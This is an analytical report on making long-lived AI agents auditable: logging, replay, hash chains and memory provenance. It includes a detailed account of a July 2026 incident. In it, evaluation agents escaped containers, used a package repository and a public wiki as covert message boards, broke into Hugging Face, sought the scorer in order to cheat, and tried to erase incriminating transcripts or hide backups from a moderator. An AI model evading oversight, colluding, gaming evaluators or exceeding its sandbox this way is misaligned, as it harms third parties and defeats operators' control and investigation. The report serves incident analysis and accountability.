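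The agent found all three faults by reading its own records, which is decent evidence that the records were useful. But Brady chose these episodes as illustrations and did not measure how often the agent's diagnoses were wrong. No one outside the project used the logs to settle a disputed decision, which would be a much better test.

Springdrift partly merges the records an agent can look up with those its operator would use to investigate it, which most agents keep separate. Some of these records are a model's own account of how a cycle went, which is weaker evidence than a list of tool calls. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for scientific research, has other agents do the auditing. They read a run's checkpoints, memory files and version history, and lay the run out as a timeline of queries, results, hypotheses and code changes. In the read-only arrangement, they have no tools for writing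 or editing files. But they can run shell commands, which can normally change files, so the protection depends on what restricts the shell.

### Whether long-lived agents need such records

Brady's strongest claim is that auditability is a prerequisite for trust, so that nobody can trust a long-lived agent, however capable or well-intentioned, if its decisions can't be reconstructed afterwards. Brady supports this claim by argument, since the deployment had no comparison with an agent that lacked the records and so could not test it.

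The argument is good for accountability. After a few weeks, an agent's behaviour depends on hundreds of stored notes that no one has read in full. When it makes a mistake, the cause may be a note from a month ago, and without records the operator can't find the note or tell whether the mistake will happen again. But the argument goes too far as a claim about trust in general, because people trust many things based on their track record, and a firm could reasonably let an unlogged agent sort its newsletters. The need for records also depends more on the stakes than on how long the agent runs. A stateless agent that sends $4,200 to the wrong account needs a record of that session just as much, although the record can be shorter.

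Records aren't sufficient for trust either. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for judging whether a company's agents are ready for use, asks for much the same evidence as the frameworks for incident reports. But it also notes that logs can show what happened without showing that any control worked. In one example, a finance agent may prepare a $75,000 payment but must not be able to send it until the required approval exists. If the payment went out without approval, a perfect log would help investigators but would not have stopped it.

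### Replaying a decision

With a stateless agent, a single call to the model has the form

y = f(v, c, s)

where y is the output, v is the exact version of the model, c is the full context and s stands for the sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of words. Earlier sessions can affect y only through c. So one complete record of v, c and s contains everything the model had to work with.

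With persistent memory, part of c comes from a store m, and each event e updates it in the way *MemoryDojo* describes:

m(t) = u(m(t−1), e(t))

Suppose the payment agent had worked through 300 sessions before Tuesday. If the log holds only Tuesday's request, an investigator needs either a snapshot of the agent's memory from that day or all 300 earlier updates in order. If the log holds the full context, the investigator can read the note that misled the agent, but still has to find out which session produced it. That session's transcript may already be gone if transcripts are kept for only 90 days.

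Keeping the events isn't always enough to rebuild the memory. In Springdrift a model writes many of the notes in memory, so running the update u again on the same events could produce different notes. The system has to save the notes themselves, as Springdrift does.

This is the strongest technical argument that statelessness helps accountability, because an investigator needs only one record for a stateless agent but may need hundreds for an agent with memory. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on agents with persistent state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) make a related point about safety. They propose five rules for such agents, including that deleting a record must also delete any summaries made from it, and say that an agent that resets satisfies all five automatically. But resetting does not guarantee that an agent meets one of these rules, which requires every action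 to link back to the records that justified it. If a stateless agent pays an invoice, the payment remains after the reset, but it has no such link unless someone logged one.

"Replay" can mean two different procedures. One is playing back the recording. *Event sourcing & replay*, the documentation for an agent tool called Loopy, defines the state at any moment as the starting state with every event logged up to then applied in order. The log already contains the result of each model and tool call, so playback calls no model and produces the same state every time. Snapshots speed up playback but don't change the result.

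The other procedure, running the model again on the saved inputs, lets investigators test causes. In the payment case, the firm could run Tuesday's call 50 times with the email that contained the new bank details and 50 times without it. If the model chose the wrong account 45 times with the email and never without it, the email very likely caused the error, and this result would be much better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

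When software reruns an agent's past work, it should return the recorded result of any irreversible action, such as a bank payment, and never repeat the action itself. Ding and colleagues describe research on agents that operators restored from a checkpoint. The restored agents worded their requests slightly differently, so outside services treated them as new requests, and an agent could repeat a payment or reuse a permission that had already been used up.

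Reruns have other limits:

- The provider may have retired the model. Playback still works, but nobody can test what the model would have done with different inputs, unless the operator ran an open-weight model and kept a copy.
- Output varies even with identical inputs. Some providers accept a seed, a number meant to make results repeatable, but according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a technical standard for recording calls to AI models, the same seed only makes the same result "more likely". One rerun that turns out differently therefore proves little.
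- Outside data changes. If the agent takes a new path in the rerun and opens a web page that it never opened on Tuesday, the log has no copy of the page and the live version may have changed.
- A saved reasoning trace may not reflect the real cause of the action, and replaying it reproduces the same text. Removing inputs one at a time can show which of them mattered, but not how the model used them.

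### What it costs to keep everything

Saving the full context of every call sounds expensive, because the software resends the whole conversation each time. Take a session of 200 calls in which each call adds 500 tokens. The first context has 500 tokens, the second has 1,000 and the last has 100,000. Saving all of them takes

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 500 × 20,100 = 10,050,000 tokens.

Saving only the additions takes 200 × 500 = 100,000 tokens, about a hundredth as much. To rebuild the context of call 120, the software joins the first 120 additions.

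Saving only the additions works as long as text is only ever added to the context. After compaction, the saved additions no longer match what the model read, so the software has to save a new full copy. An opening section like Springdrift's, which can run to about 2,000 tokens, would also need saving each time it changed. If it changed on all 200 calls, that would add 400,000 tokens and bring the total to 500,000, still a twentieth of what full copies would take. Saving only additions is also more fragile than saving full copies. If the 50th addition is lost, 151 of the 200 contexts are incomplete, because every context from call 50 onwards depends on it.

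For a small operator, even full copies take up little storage. A token is about four characters of English, so the 10.8 million tokens that Springdrift used would come to roughly 43 megabytes of text, and saving it all would about double the storage. A company running a million of the 200-call sessions a day would need about 40 terabytes a day for full copies and 0.4 for additions, so it would have a good reason to save only the additions.

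### Making alterations visible

An append-only file is only a convention, because anyone who can write to the disk can open the file and edit an old line. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and a changed text almost certainly gives a different one. In a chain, the code for each entry also covers the code before it:

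h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

where e(i) is entry i. For a worked example, take a toy version of H: multiply the previous code by 7, add the amount of the payment and keep the last three digits, starting from a code of 1. The log has three payments, and somebody later changes the second from $4,200 to $420.

| Entry | Original payment | Original code | Payment after the change | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
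| 1 | $250 | 257 | $250 | 257 |
| 2 | $4,200 | 999 | $420 | 219 |
| 3 | $90 | 083 | $90 | 623 |

If the forger changes only the amount, the stored code 999 no longer fits the entry. If the forger also replaces 999 with 219, the code for the third entry no longer fits. But if the forger recalculates every later code too, all the codes fit. The only way to catch this is to compare the new last code, 623, with a copy of the original, 083, kept by somebody else, such as an auditor or a customer. The toy function is also far too weak, since a payment of $5,200 would have given 999 as well. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody can feasibly find a different entry that gives the same code.

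Git links its snapshots in a similar way, so Springdrift already has such a chain. The optional copy on another machine can serve as the outside record, although an operator who controls both machines could rewrite both copies.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If Springdrift had hashed the sub-agent's message of 21 March, the chain would have protected a record that named the wrong author. It also can't show that the log is complete. If the software had never logged the $4,200 payment, the chain would have two entries and every code would fit. Cutting entries off the end also leaves a valid chain, and the cut is detectable only if someone outside holds a later code. OpenTelemetry (2026) describes the same problem in monitoring software, where an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting. To find a missing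 payment, the firm has to compare the log with something the agent's software didn't produce, such as the bank statement.

### Where a memory came from

Investigating an agent with memory also requires provenance records for the notes it used, including any later changes, such as combining several notes into a summary. Ding and colleagues explain that an audit fails without these records because the auditor can see what the memory contains now but can't trace how it came to contain it, and has to guess which note led to the action.

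They classified 435 works according to the stages of memory that each one deals with. A work could count towards several stages.

| Stage or property | Works out of 435 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving memories | 269 | 62% |
| Writing memories | 200 | 46% |
| Provenance | 153 | 35% |
| Audit | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rollback (undoing the effects of a bad memory) | 27 | 6% |

None of the works reported how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it requires. Ding and colleagues searched especially hard for research on audit, deletion and rollback, so a neutral sample might well have contained even less of it. They describe the figures as rough estimates, and two people classifying the same works did not always agree. The share of works that address forgetting, audit or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. However, works were counted even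 if they only addressed a stage, so the 88 works on audit do not necessarily provide 88 systems that an auditor could use.

Some designs in the survey sign each memory entry and link the entries by hashes. Another uses a graph to record which memories derive from which, and blocks actions that trace back to an untrusted outside source. If removing an entry breaks the ledger, the operator can't honour a request to erase someone's data. A graph lets the operator delete an entry along with everything derived from it, but only if the links survive, and summarising often destroys them. One solution is to chain only the hashes and keep the text elsewhere. The operator can then delete the text, and the chain still shows that an entry existed and when.

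Everyday products offer less than Springdrift does. Ding and colleagues reviewed the public documentation for assistants including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Code. They found that users can generally view, edit or switch off memory, but the documentation rarely describes a way to see where a derived memory came from or which actions it influenced.

### What tracing tools record by default

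Few firms will build their own Springdrift. Many already use tracing tools, which record each operation in a piece of software so that engineers can find faults. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for these records, and its conventions for generative AI give standard names to the details of a model or tool call. They divide the details roughly as follows:

| Recorded as standard, where available | Recorded only if the operator opts in |
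|---|---|
| Type of operation and provider | System instructions |
| Model requested and model that replied | Messages sent to the model |
| Conversation identifier | Messages the model returned |
| Sampling settings and token counts | Definitions of the available tools |
| Name of the tool and identifier of the call | Arguments passed to the tool and the result |

By default, these tools do not capture message content. OpenTelemetry gives sensible reasons: the content is often sensitive and large, storing it costs money, and engineers monitoring a system's performance shouldn't necessarily read its users' conversations. For live systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference in the trace.

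For the payment, the default trace would show which model called the payment tool, at what time on Tuesday, and in which conversation. It would not include the account number, the amount, the bank's reply or the email the model had read. In the replay formula, the trace provides v and s but not c.

Even with content switched on, the trace may be incomplete, because the conventions let tools shorten or filter messages. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) lists as an advantage that a firm's existing rules for sampling and redaction apply automatically to AI traces. Sampling means keeping only a fraction of the traces, which is fine for measuring average speed. But if the firm keeps one trace in ten, there is a 90% chance that it discarded the one for the $4,200 payment. To allow for this, OpenTelemetry advises that any function that uploads content to separate storage should run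 whether or not the trace is kept.

The conventions are also unfinished, and their defaults could change before an official release. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026), and that repository still had no official release in late August (Wang, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026).

Other logs have similar defaults. *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) describes what happened when the team behind Kubo, a software product, began running an AI agent on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. There were signs that the agent had changed something in the cluster, but the audit log showed only that a certain account had made a request at a certain time. Kubernetes can record the full content of requests and replies, but many installations keep only the basic details to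 save space. The team had also run several agent tasks under one account, so they all appeared in the log under the same name. Recording more detail fixes the first problem, but only for later requests. On the second, the team cites a warning that nobody can add an identity to log entries after they are written.

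## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The test gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own container with no direct internet access. Some got out, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

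Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack.

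Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. In OpenAI's testing, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents looked for ways to cheat but expected an automatic scorer to catch them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

### A common memory for isolated runs

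OpenAI ran a shared package repository, using a program called Artifactory, so that the containers could install the software the agents needed. Artifactory keeps copies of what its users fetch and does not hide one user's activity from another, so an agent could see signs of other agents and leave text where they would find it. Agents used the repository as a message board in May, and again in July after OpenAI had rebuilt it. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the main board.

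Each run still started with no memory of earlier runs. But once an agent found the board, it could read what hundreds of others had learned, and its own discoveries stayed there after its run ended. According to OpenAI, some agents in earlier training runs had first written notes into shared systems as external memory, and other agents then found the notes and realised that they were not the only agents there.

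The agent that started the main July board called itself PHASEONE10841. It had decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget found the board and asked for PHASEONE10841's notes. PHASEONE10841 compressed them, posted them in pieces and left the research to the new agent, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. METR checked 30 runs at random and found that nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to this second agent.

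OpenAI disrupted the agents' collusion by replacing the repository on 6 July, but the agents had a new board within about two days. This counts against Drexler's argument that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. The case fits much better with Drexler's other argument, that restricting the information that crosses a system's boundaries limits what the system can do. METR believes that the agents together reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent could not have reached alone, and they did so because information crossed a boundary that OpenAI thought was closed.

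Emptying the board also left the model unchanged. OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the attack while agents had an earlier board, and found that this training had rewarded using improvised channels. A new agent with no notes could therefore still be inclined to look for other agents. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access.

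The board also makes individual actions harder to explain. An agent's context held messages from other runs, so its transcript can show that it followed another agent's suggestion but not why that agent made it. To find that out, an investigator needs the second agent's transcript, and perhaps the transcripts of any agents whose messages the second agent had read.

### The warnings in May and June

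OpenAI had evidence of the message board well before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the repository as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents overloaded the repository and it went down. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, replaced it and removed some of the weaknesses. Cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July, four days before the breach of Hugging Face.

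Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about it, or what the communication meant, during the July rebuild. The failure was therefore not a lack of records. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI has since changed its procedures. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the people on call can end an experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what to look for, and the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, didn't stop anything.

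OpenAI handled the old repository's contents better. The replacement started empty, so agents could no longer read the earlier messages, but OpenAI kept the old storage. A firm should take the same precaution with a poisoned memory.

### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attacker had taken its data.

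On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's responders to an account on an outside storage service where agents had been keeping files, including Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI reported the credentials to Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's repository. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

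The match depended on records that both companies had kept. Hugging Face knew which credentials an attacker had taken, and OpenAI knew which credentials its agents had collected, so no agent had to remember anything. But the match did not come until a week after the attack had ended.

Credentials were much less help in identifying individual runs. Before the July rebuild, OpenAI had given many runs the same repository login, so the repository's records could show that an agent had done something, but not which one. Kubo's developers had the same problem when several tasks shared an account. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs on 5 and 6 July. The board that agents then built didn't reliably identify runs either, because agents could post under any name without proving who they were.

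At Hugging Face, the agents used real users' credentials, so the account recorded for an action could belong to someone who had nothing to do with it. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and warned that attacks by agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" (Fortune, 2026).

The agents also had trouble telling each other apart. On 13 July, one of them accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, and by the end of the day 19 had published keys and signed 429 messages. An investigator can use valid signatures to establish that two messages came from the same key, but still needs the transcripts to establish which run held the key.

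### Matching messages to runs

METR worked mainly with a copy of the main board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. The copy had 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of about 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were separate messages. Each transcript contained the actions and raw reasoning of a single run. AI agents working for METR searched the transcripts for the action that had posted a message to match it to a run. They could also look for the runs that had read the message.

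METR also used the copy of the board to check whether transcripts were missing, much as the payment firm would use its bank statement to find a payment missing from the log.

METR at first had about 285 very long transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The check showed that these covered less than half of the activity, and probably nearer 30%. METR took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack and could trace only three of them to a run. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. In a larger check of about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, OpenAI traced a quarter.

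OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The selection was simpler this time and included every ExploitGym run by either model between 7 and 13 July whose transcript mentioned the board's location. METR drew 100 messages at random and repeated the test.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
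| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the agent that probably wrote a script that posted the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, perhaps because a script posted one message after its agent's transcript had ended, and that message would fit two rows. Elsewhere METR counts 93 complete matches, six partial matches and one failure.

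METR concludes from this that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. By the usual statistical calculation, 99 matches out of 100 are compatible with a true share of about 95% or more, and 93 out of 100 with a share of about 86% to 97%. "Well over 95%" is therefore slightly stronger than the sample supports, but the general conclusion is sound.

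Both figures cover only the main board. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the repository. METR found the estimate plausible but did not examine it closely. Agents also exchanged some files through outside services. Some agents altered parts of their own transcripts. METR found such alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, and all of them were small tests.

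With the fuller set, METR could trace almost any message to its author, and confirmed that a name on the board usually belonged to one agent throughout. It also found that about 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### Working out when things happened

OpenAI's transcripts gave a rough start and end time for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. This matters for questions of responsibility, because the order of events shows who could have influenced whom. Two agents, for example, each created a personal mailbox on the board, about five hours apart. Without times, METR couldn't have said which came first, let alone whether one had copied the other. (It believes that the second agent had the idea independently.)

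METR found a way to estimate the times. Agents often saw the real time while they worked, for instance when they ran a command that prints the date. Each such moment fixed one step of the transcript to the clock. METR then spread the steps in between evenly. If step *a* happened at time t(a) and step *b* at t(b), the estimate for a step *k* between them is

t(k) = t(a) + (t(b) − t(a)) × (k − a)/(b − a)

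Suppose step 100 happened at 10:00 and step 200 at 10:50. Step 140 is 40% of the way between them, so the estimate is 10:20. But if the first step after 10:00 was a 40-minute download, step 140 happened at about 10:44. The method works well only when the agent sees the time often.

To test this method, METR hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to come in clusters, where estimating is easy. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The times METR had treated as known were within seconds of the exact times, and its estimates were within a few minutes.

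The results agree with OpenAI's table of events. METR puts the agents' first command on a Hugging Face machine at around 16:00 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 16:07. METR used OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details, so the agreement isn't fully independent. METR would not have had to work out the times if the transcripts had included a timestamp for every action.

### What the resets erased

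Containers reset from time to time during the runs. OpenAI redacted how the resets worked and how often they happened. According to METR, a reset wiped the recent part of the agent's transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state, but whatever the agent had posted on the board in the meantime remained.

Suppose an agent posts a message at 13:50, and a reset at 14:00 returns it to its 13:30 state. The agent has no memory of the message, and its transcript no longer contains the action that posted it or the reasoning behind that action. The message is still on the board under the agent's name. Something close to this happened to the agent behind both reset cases in METR's sample. In its later reasoning, it remarked on messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending.

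Clearing an agent's context usually doesn't affect the operator's log, but these resets damaged both. An investigator could not have learned about the missing half hour by questioning the agent or reading its transcript. The board kept a partial record only because the agents happened to be writing to each other.

METR estimates that resets erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Its calculation first gave 7.5%, which METR considers too high for reasons that OpenAI redacted, so outsiders can't check the correction. The message sample only weakly supports the lower figure, since two losses in 100 could reflect a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 7%.

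The losses were also uneven because the resets came in waves, one late on 9 July and two larger ones late on 10 July and early on 11 July. Agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July and first extracted data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July. An average of 3–4% may therefore understate how much is missing from the hours when the attack developed.

Some agents wanted a reset because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts, and they hoped a reset would remove the part that showed them cheating. METR saw many failed attempts to trigger a reset and no successful ones up to 13 July. But it notes that it might have missed a successful one, because the reset would have wiped the recent history. The same problem would arise in any system where a reset can erase the only record of what caused it.

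This is good evidence that an operator should not rely on a transcript that a reset can roll back. If a reset rolled back the invented payment agent's transcript just after the $4,200 payment, the firm would have the bank's record of the payment but would lose the context and reasoning behind it. A firm with one agent working alone would also have no message board to consult.

The board was a poor substitute for a log because agents could write anything on it, and some tried to edit or delete messages. By 19 July, agents had enough access to make such changes fairly easily, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed anything important but can't rule it out.

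The incident is much weaker evidence that resets make agents unaccountable. The gaps were small, and METR connected 99 of its 100 sampled messages to an agent. In that sample, resets accounted for two missing actions, while an ordinary data-collection fault, transcripts that stopped too early, accounted for three. The resets also happened in the middle of runs, some of which lasted for days. An operator who starts each session afresh can save the finished transcript first and lose none of the record. For resets during a run, operators can send each action to a separate, ideally tamper-evident log as it happens, and record there when a reset occurred and how far back it took the agent.

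### Using AI to read the record

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Semafor compares them to about 10,000 typical novels, which would take 27 years to read at one a day. METR's three investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided.

The analysis agents made mistakes that took a while to spot. One left out a large amount of data when it made a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for the investigators to check thoroughly.

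The analysis agents also often took on the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as harmless. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, which METR asked to review the case, suggested that the first analysis might have been too severe, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change. But those agents had no authority to approve anything at Hugging Face, so an investigator who relied on their approval would have wrongly concluded that the change was authorised.

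METR also says it can't rule out deliberate deception. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and METR worried that reading about cooperation between agents might encourage it to cover for them. METR noticed no lies, but was not confident that it would have noticed them. Giving a sample of the transcripts to a model from another developer would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to let confidential material leave the company.

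These weaknesses matter most in explaining why the agents acted. METR had an analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and list the apparent motive or motives of each.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other runs | 89 |
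| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis agent judged that about 60 of the agents were mainly after the scorer and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's report, by contrast, presents the attack mostly as a search for solutions. The two accounts overlap because many agents wanted both, and METR notes that the motives were often hard to separate. Investigators had the raw reasoning from more than a thousand runs, but they were still less sure of the agents' motives than of their actions.

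### Who controlled the evidence

METR took no payment and praises OpenAI for its openness. The praise is partly deserved, since few companies have let outsiders read so much. But the investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each set of data, so OpenAI decided what they could see. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits that it considered future cooperation while editing, because a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting investigators.

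The investigators also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and restricted access to it. This was sensible for safety, but it meant that METR couldn't rerun an agent's first encounter with the board, with and without particular messages, to see which messages led it to join in. OpenAI still has the model, so it could allow such tests later.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know which. The software that starts and stops the runs would be a better place to look for the answer than the transcripts, which record only what the agents did and saw.

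OpenAI's report also leaves out the prompt, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR reports that the agents were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Without the exact wording, outsiders can't judge whether the prompt made things worse, which would bear on how much responsibility lies with the people who set up the test.

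OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Within that period, METR saw only one transcript from before the repository was replaced on 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. METR's remit also didn't cover whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, so evidence of other targets had to be sought elsewhere, such as on public websites.

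## Agents traced on public websites and in a UK government test

After the Hugging Face attack, several groups of researchers searched the public web for other traces of AI agents, without the kind of company records that METR had used. They found a good deal, including an episode that OpenAI had not made public, but they often couldn't tell which model had acted or what its operator had asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident that July and could answer both questions within about a week because it had a transcript of every run.

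### Posts on a German wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report led by a research group called the Nightingale Collective. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. News reports give different numbers of posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) puts all 18,000 on the wiki, SiliconANGLE puts roughly 17,000 there, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, gives more than 15,000.

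The researchers found the wiki by guessing how agents might get around a common restriction. Operators often let agents read the web but block them from posting to it, and some old software lets visitors edit a page with a type of request normally used only for reading. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, recounts that the researchers asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of software might have this flaw, and its answers included early wikis. A search like this mostly finds agents that took the expected route, so the 18,000 posts are a minimum.

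The agents seem to have been working on web research tasks with a time limit, and they left each other answers. TechSpot reports that some agents could reply almost at once because others had already answered the same questions. Even if each run began with no memory, the wiki served as a shared memory, much as OpenAI's package repository did before the Hugging Face attack.

Agents began posting on DSEwiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and started deleting their pages. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and when they saw the order in which the moderator was working, they put backup copies where the moderator would reach them last. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

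The moderator had deleted the pages, but a wiki normally keeps earlier versions so that people can undo vandalism. The researchers rebuilt the pages from this edit history and published the result, which Willison turned into a database that anyone can search. Outsiders who doubt the researchers' reading of a message can therefore look it up, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with the transcripts METR read.

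The wiki showed when agents posted, which made it a better record in that respect than OpenAI's transcripts of the July attack. TechSpot describes one agent posting a way around a restriction and another reporting 14 minutes later that it had worked. OpenAI's transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate the time between them.

### What tied the posts to OpenAI

The agents used more than 3,700 names, and roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence of a link to OpenAI, because anyone can type any name into a wiki. About 98.5% of the edits came from the network addresses of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which is consistent with OpenAI but also with any other Azure customer. The researchers also pointed to requests from ChatGPT to fetch the pages, but ordinary ChatGPT users could have caused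 some of those.

Visits to the wiki from network addresses that belonged to OpenAI are harder to dismiss. Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. The visits alone show only that somebody at the company had looked at the wiki, but the agents had carried on through nearly three weeks of deletions, so the sudden stop suggests that someone who controlled them had ended the runs.

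Together these clues made a strong circumstantial case against one company, but they did not identify a model, a run or a prompt. They also did not show how many agents were involved, since one agent can post under several names. METR, which had OpenAI's transcripts, could usually trace a message to the action that posted it.

The public record, including the wiki's edit history, also doesn't show why agents chose such an obscure site. Willison suggests that the agents were still in training, and that training may have fixed the wiki's location in the model, so new agents could find it from the start. If so, resetting the agents between runs would not have removed that information. OpenAI's training records could show whether this happened.

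### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it, and did not say when it had found out. The company called it the "wiki incident" and treated it as a case of misalignment like others it had already disclosed. It said the industry has no standard for reporting such cases and promised a reporting framework of its own.

Reuters's sources put that date weeks before publication. They also said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI replied that claims about its legal team discouraging the investigation were false. Willison calls this denial "quite narrow", and it does not address the timing. The European Commission told reporters that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but did not say when. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether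 it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer.

Outsiders established what the agents had written and when, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. OpenAI's internal alerts and messages would presumably show when the company first knew, but nobody has published them.

### Forty-eight hours with public data

Volunteers soon found more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports discoveries well beyond the wiki within a week, and Fortune (2026) reports 12 further websites. In late September, the company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours investigating agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September.

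Using only public data, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that agents had got into test versions of several organisations' websites, some of which returned data. Agents had also probed a wider set of sites, including those of the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data the agents tried to get looks harmless, such as Australian prescription figures and United Nations trade statistics, and the agents' work may have been part of an evaluation. But when they had trouble getting it, they used outside web services to open pages for them, looked for exposed configuration files and tried to create accounts.

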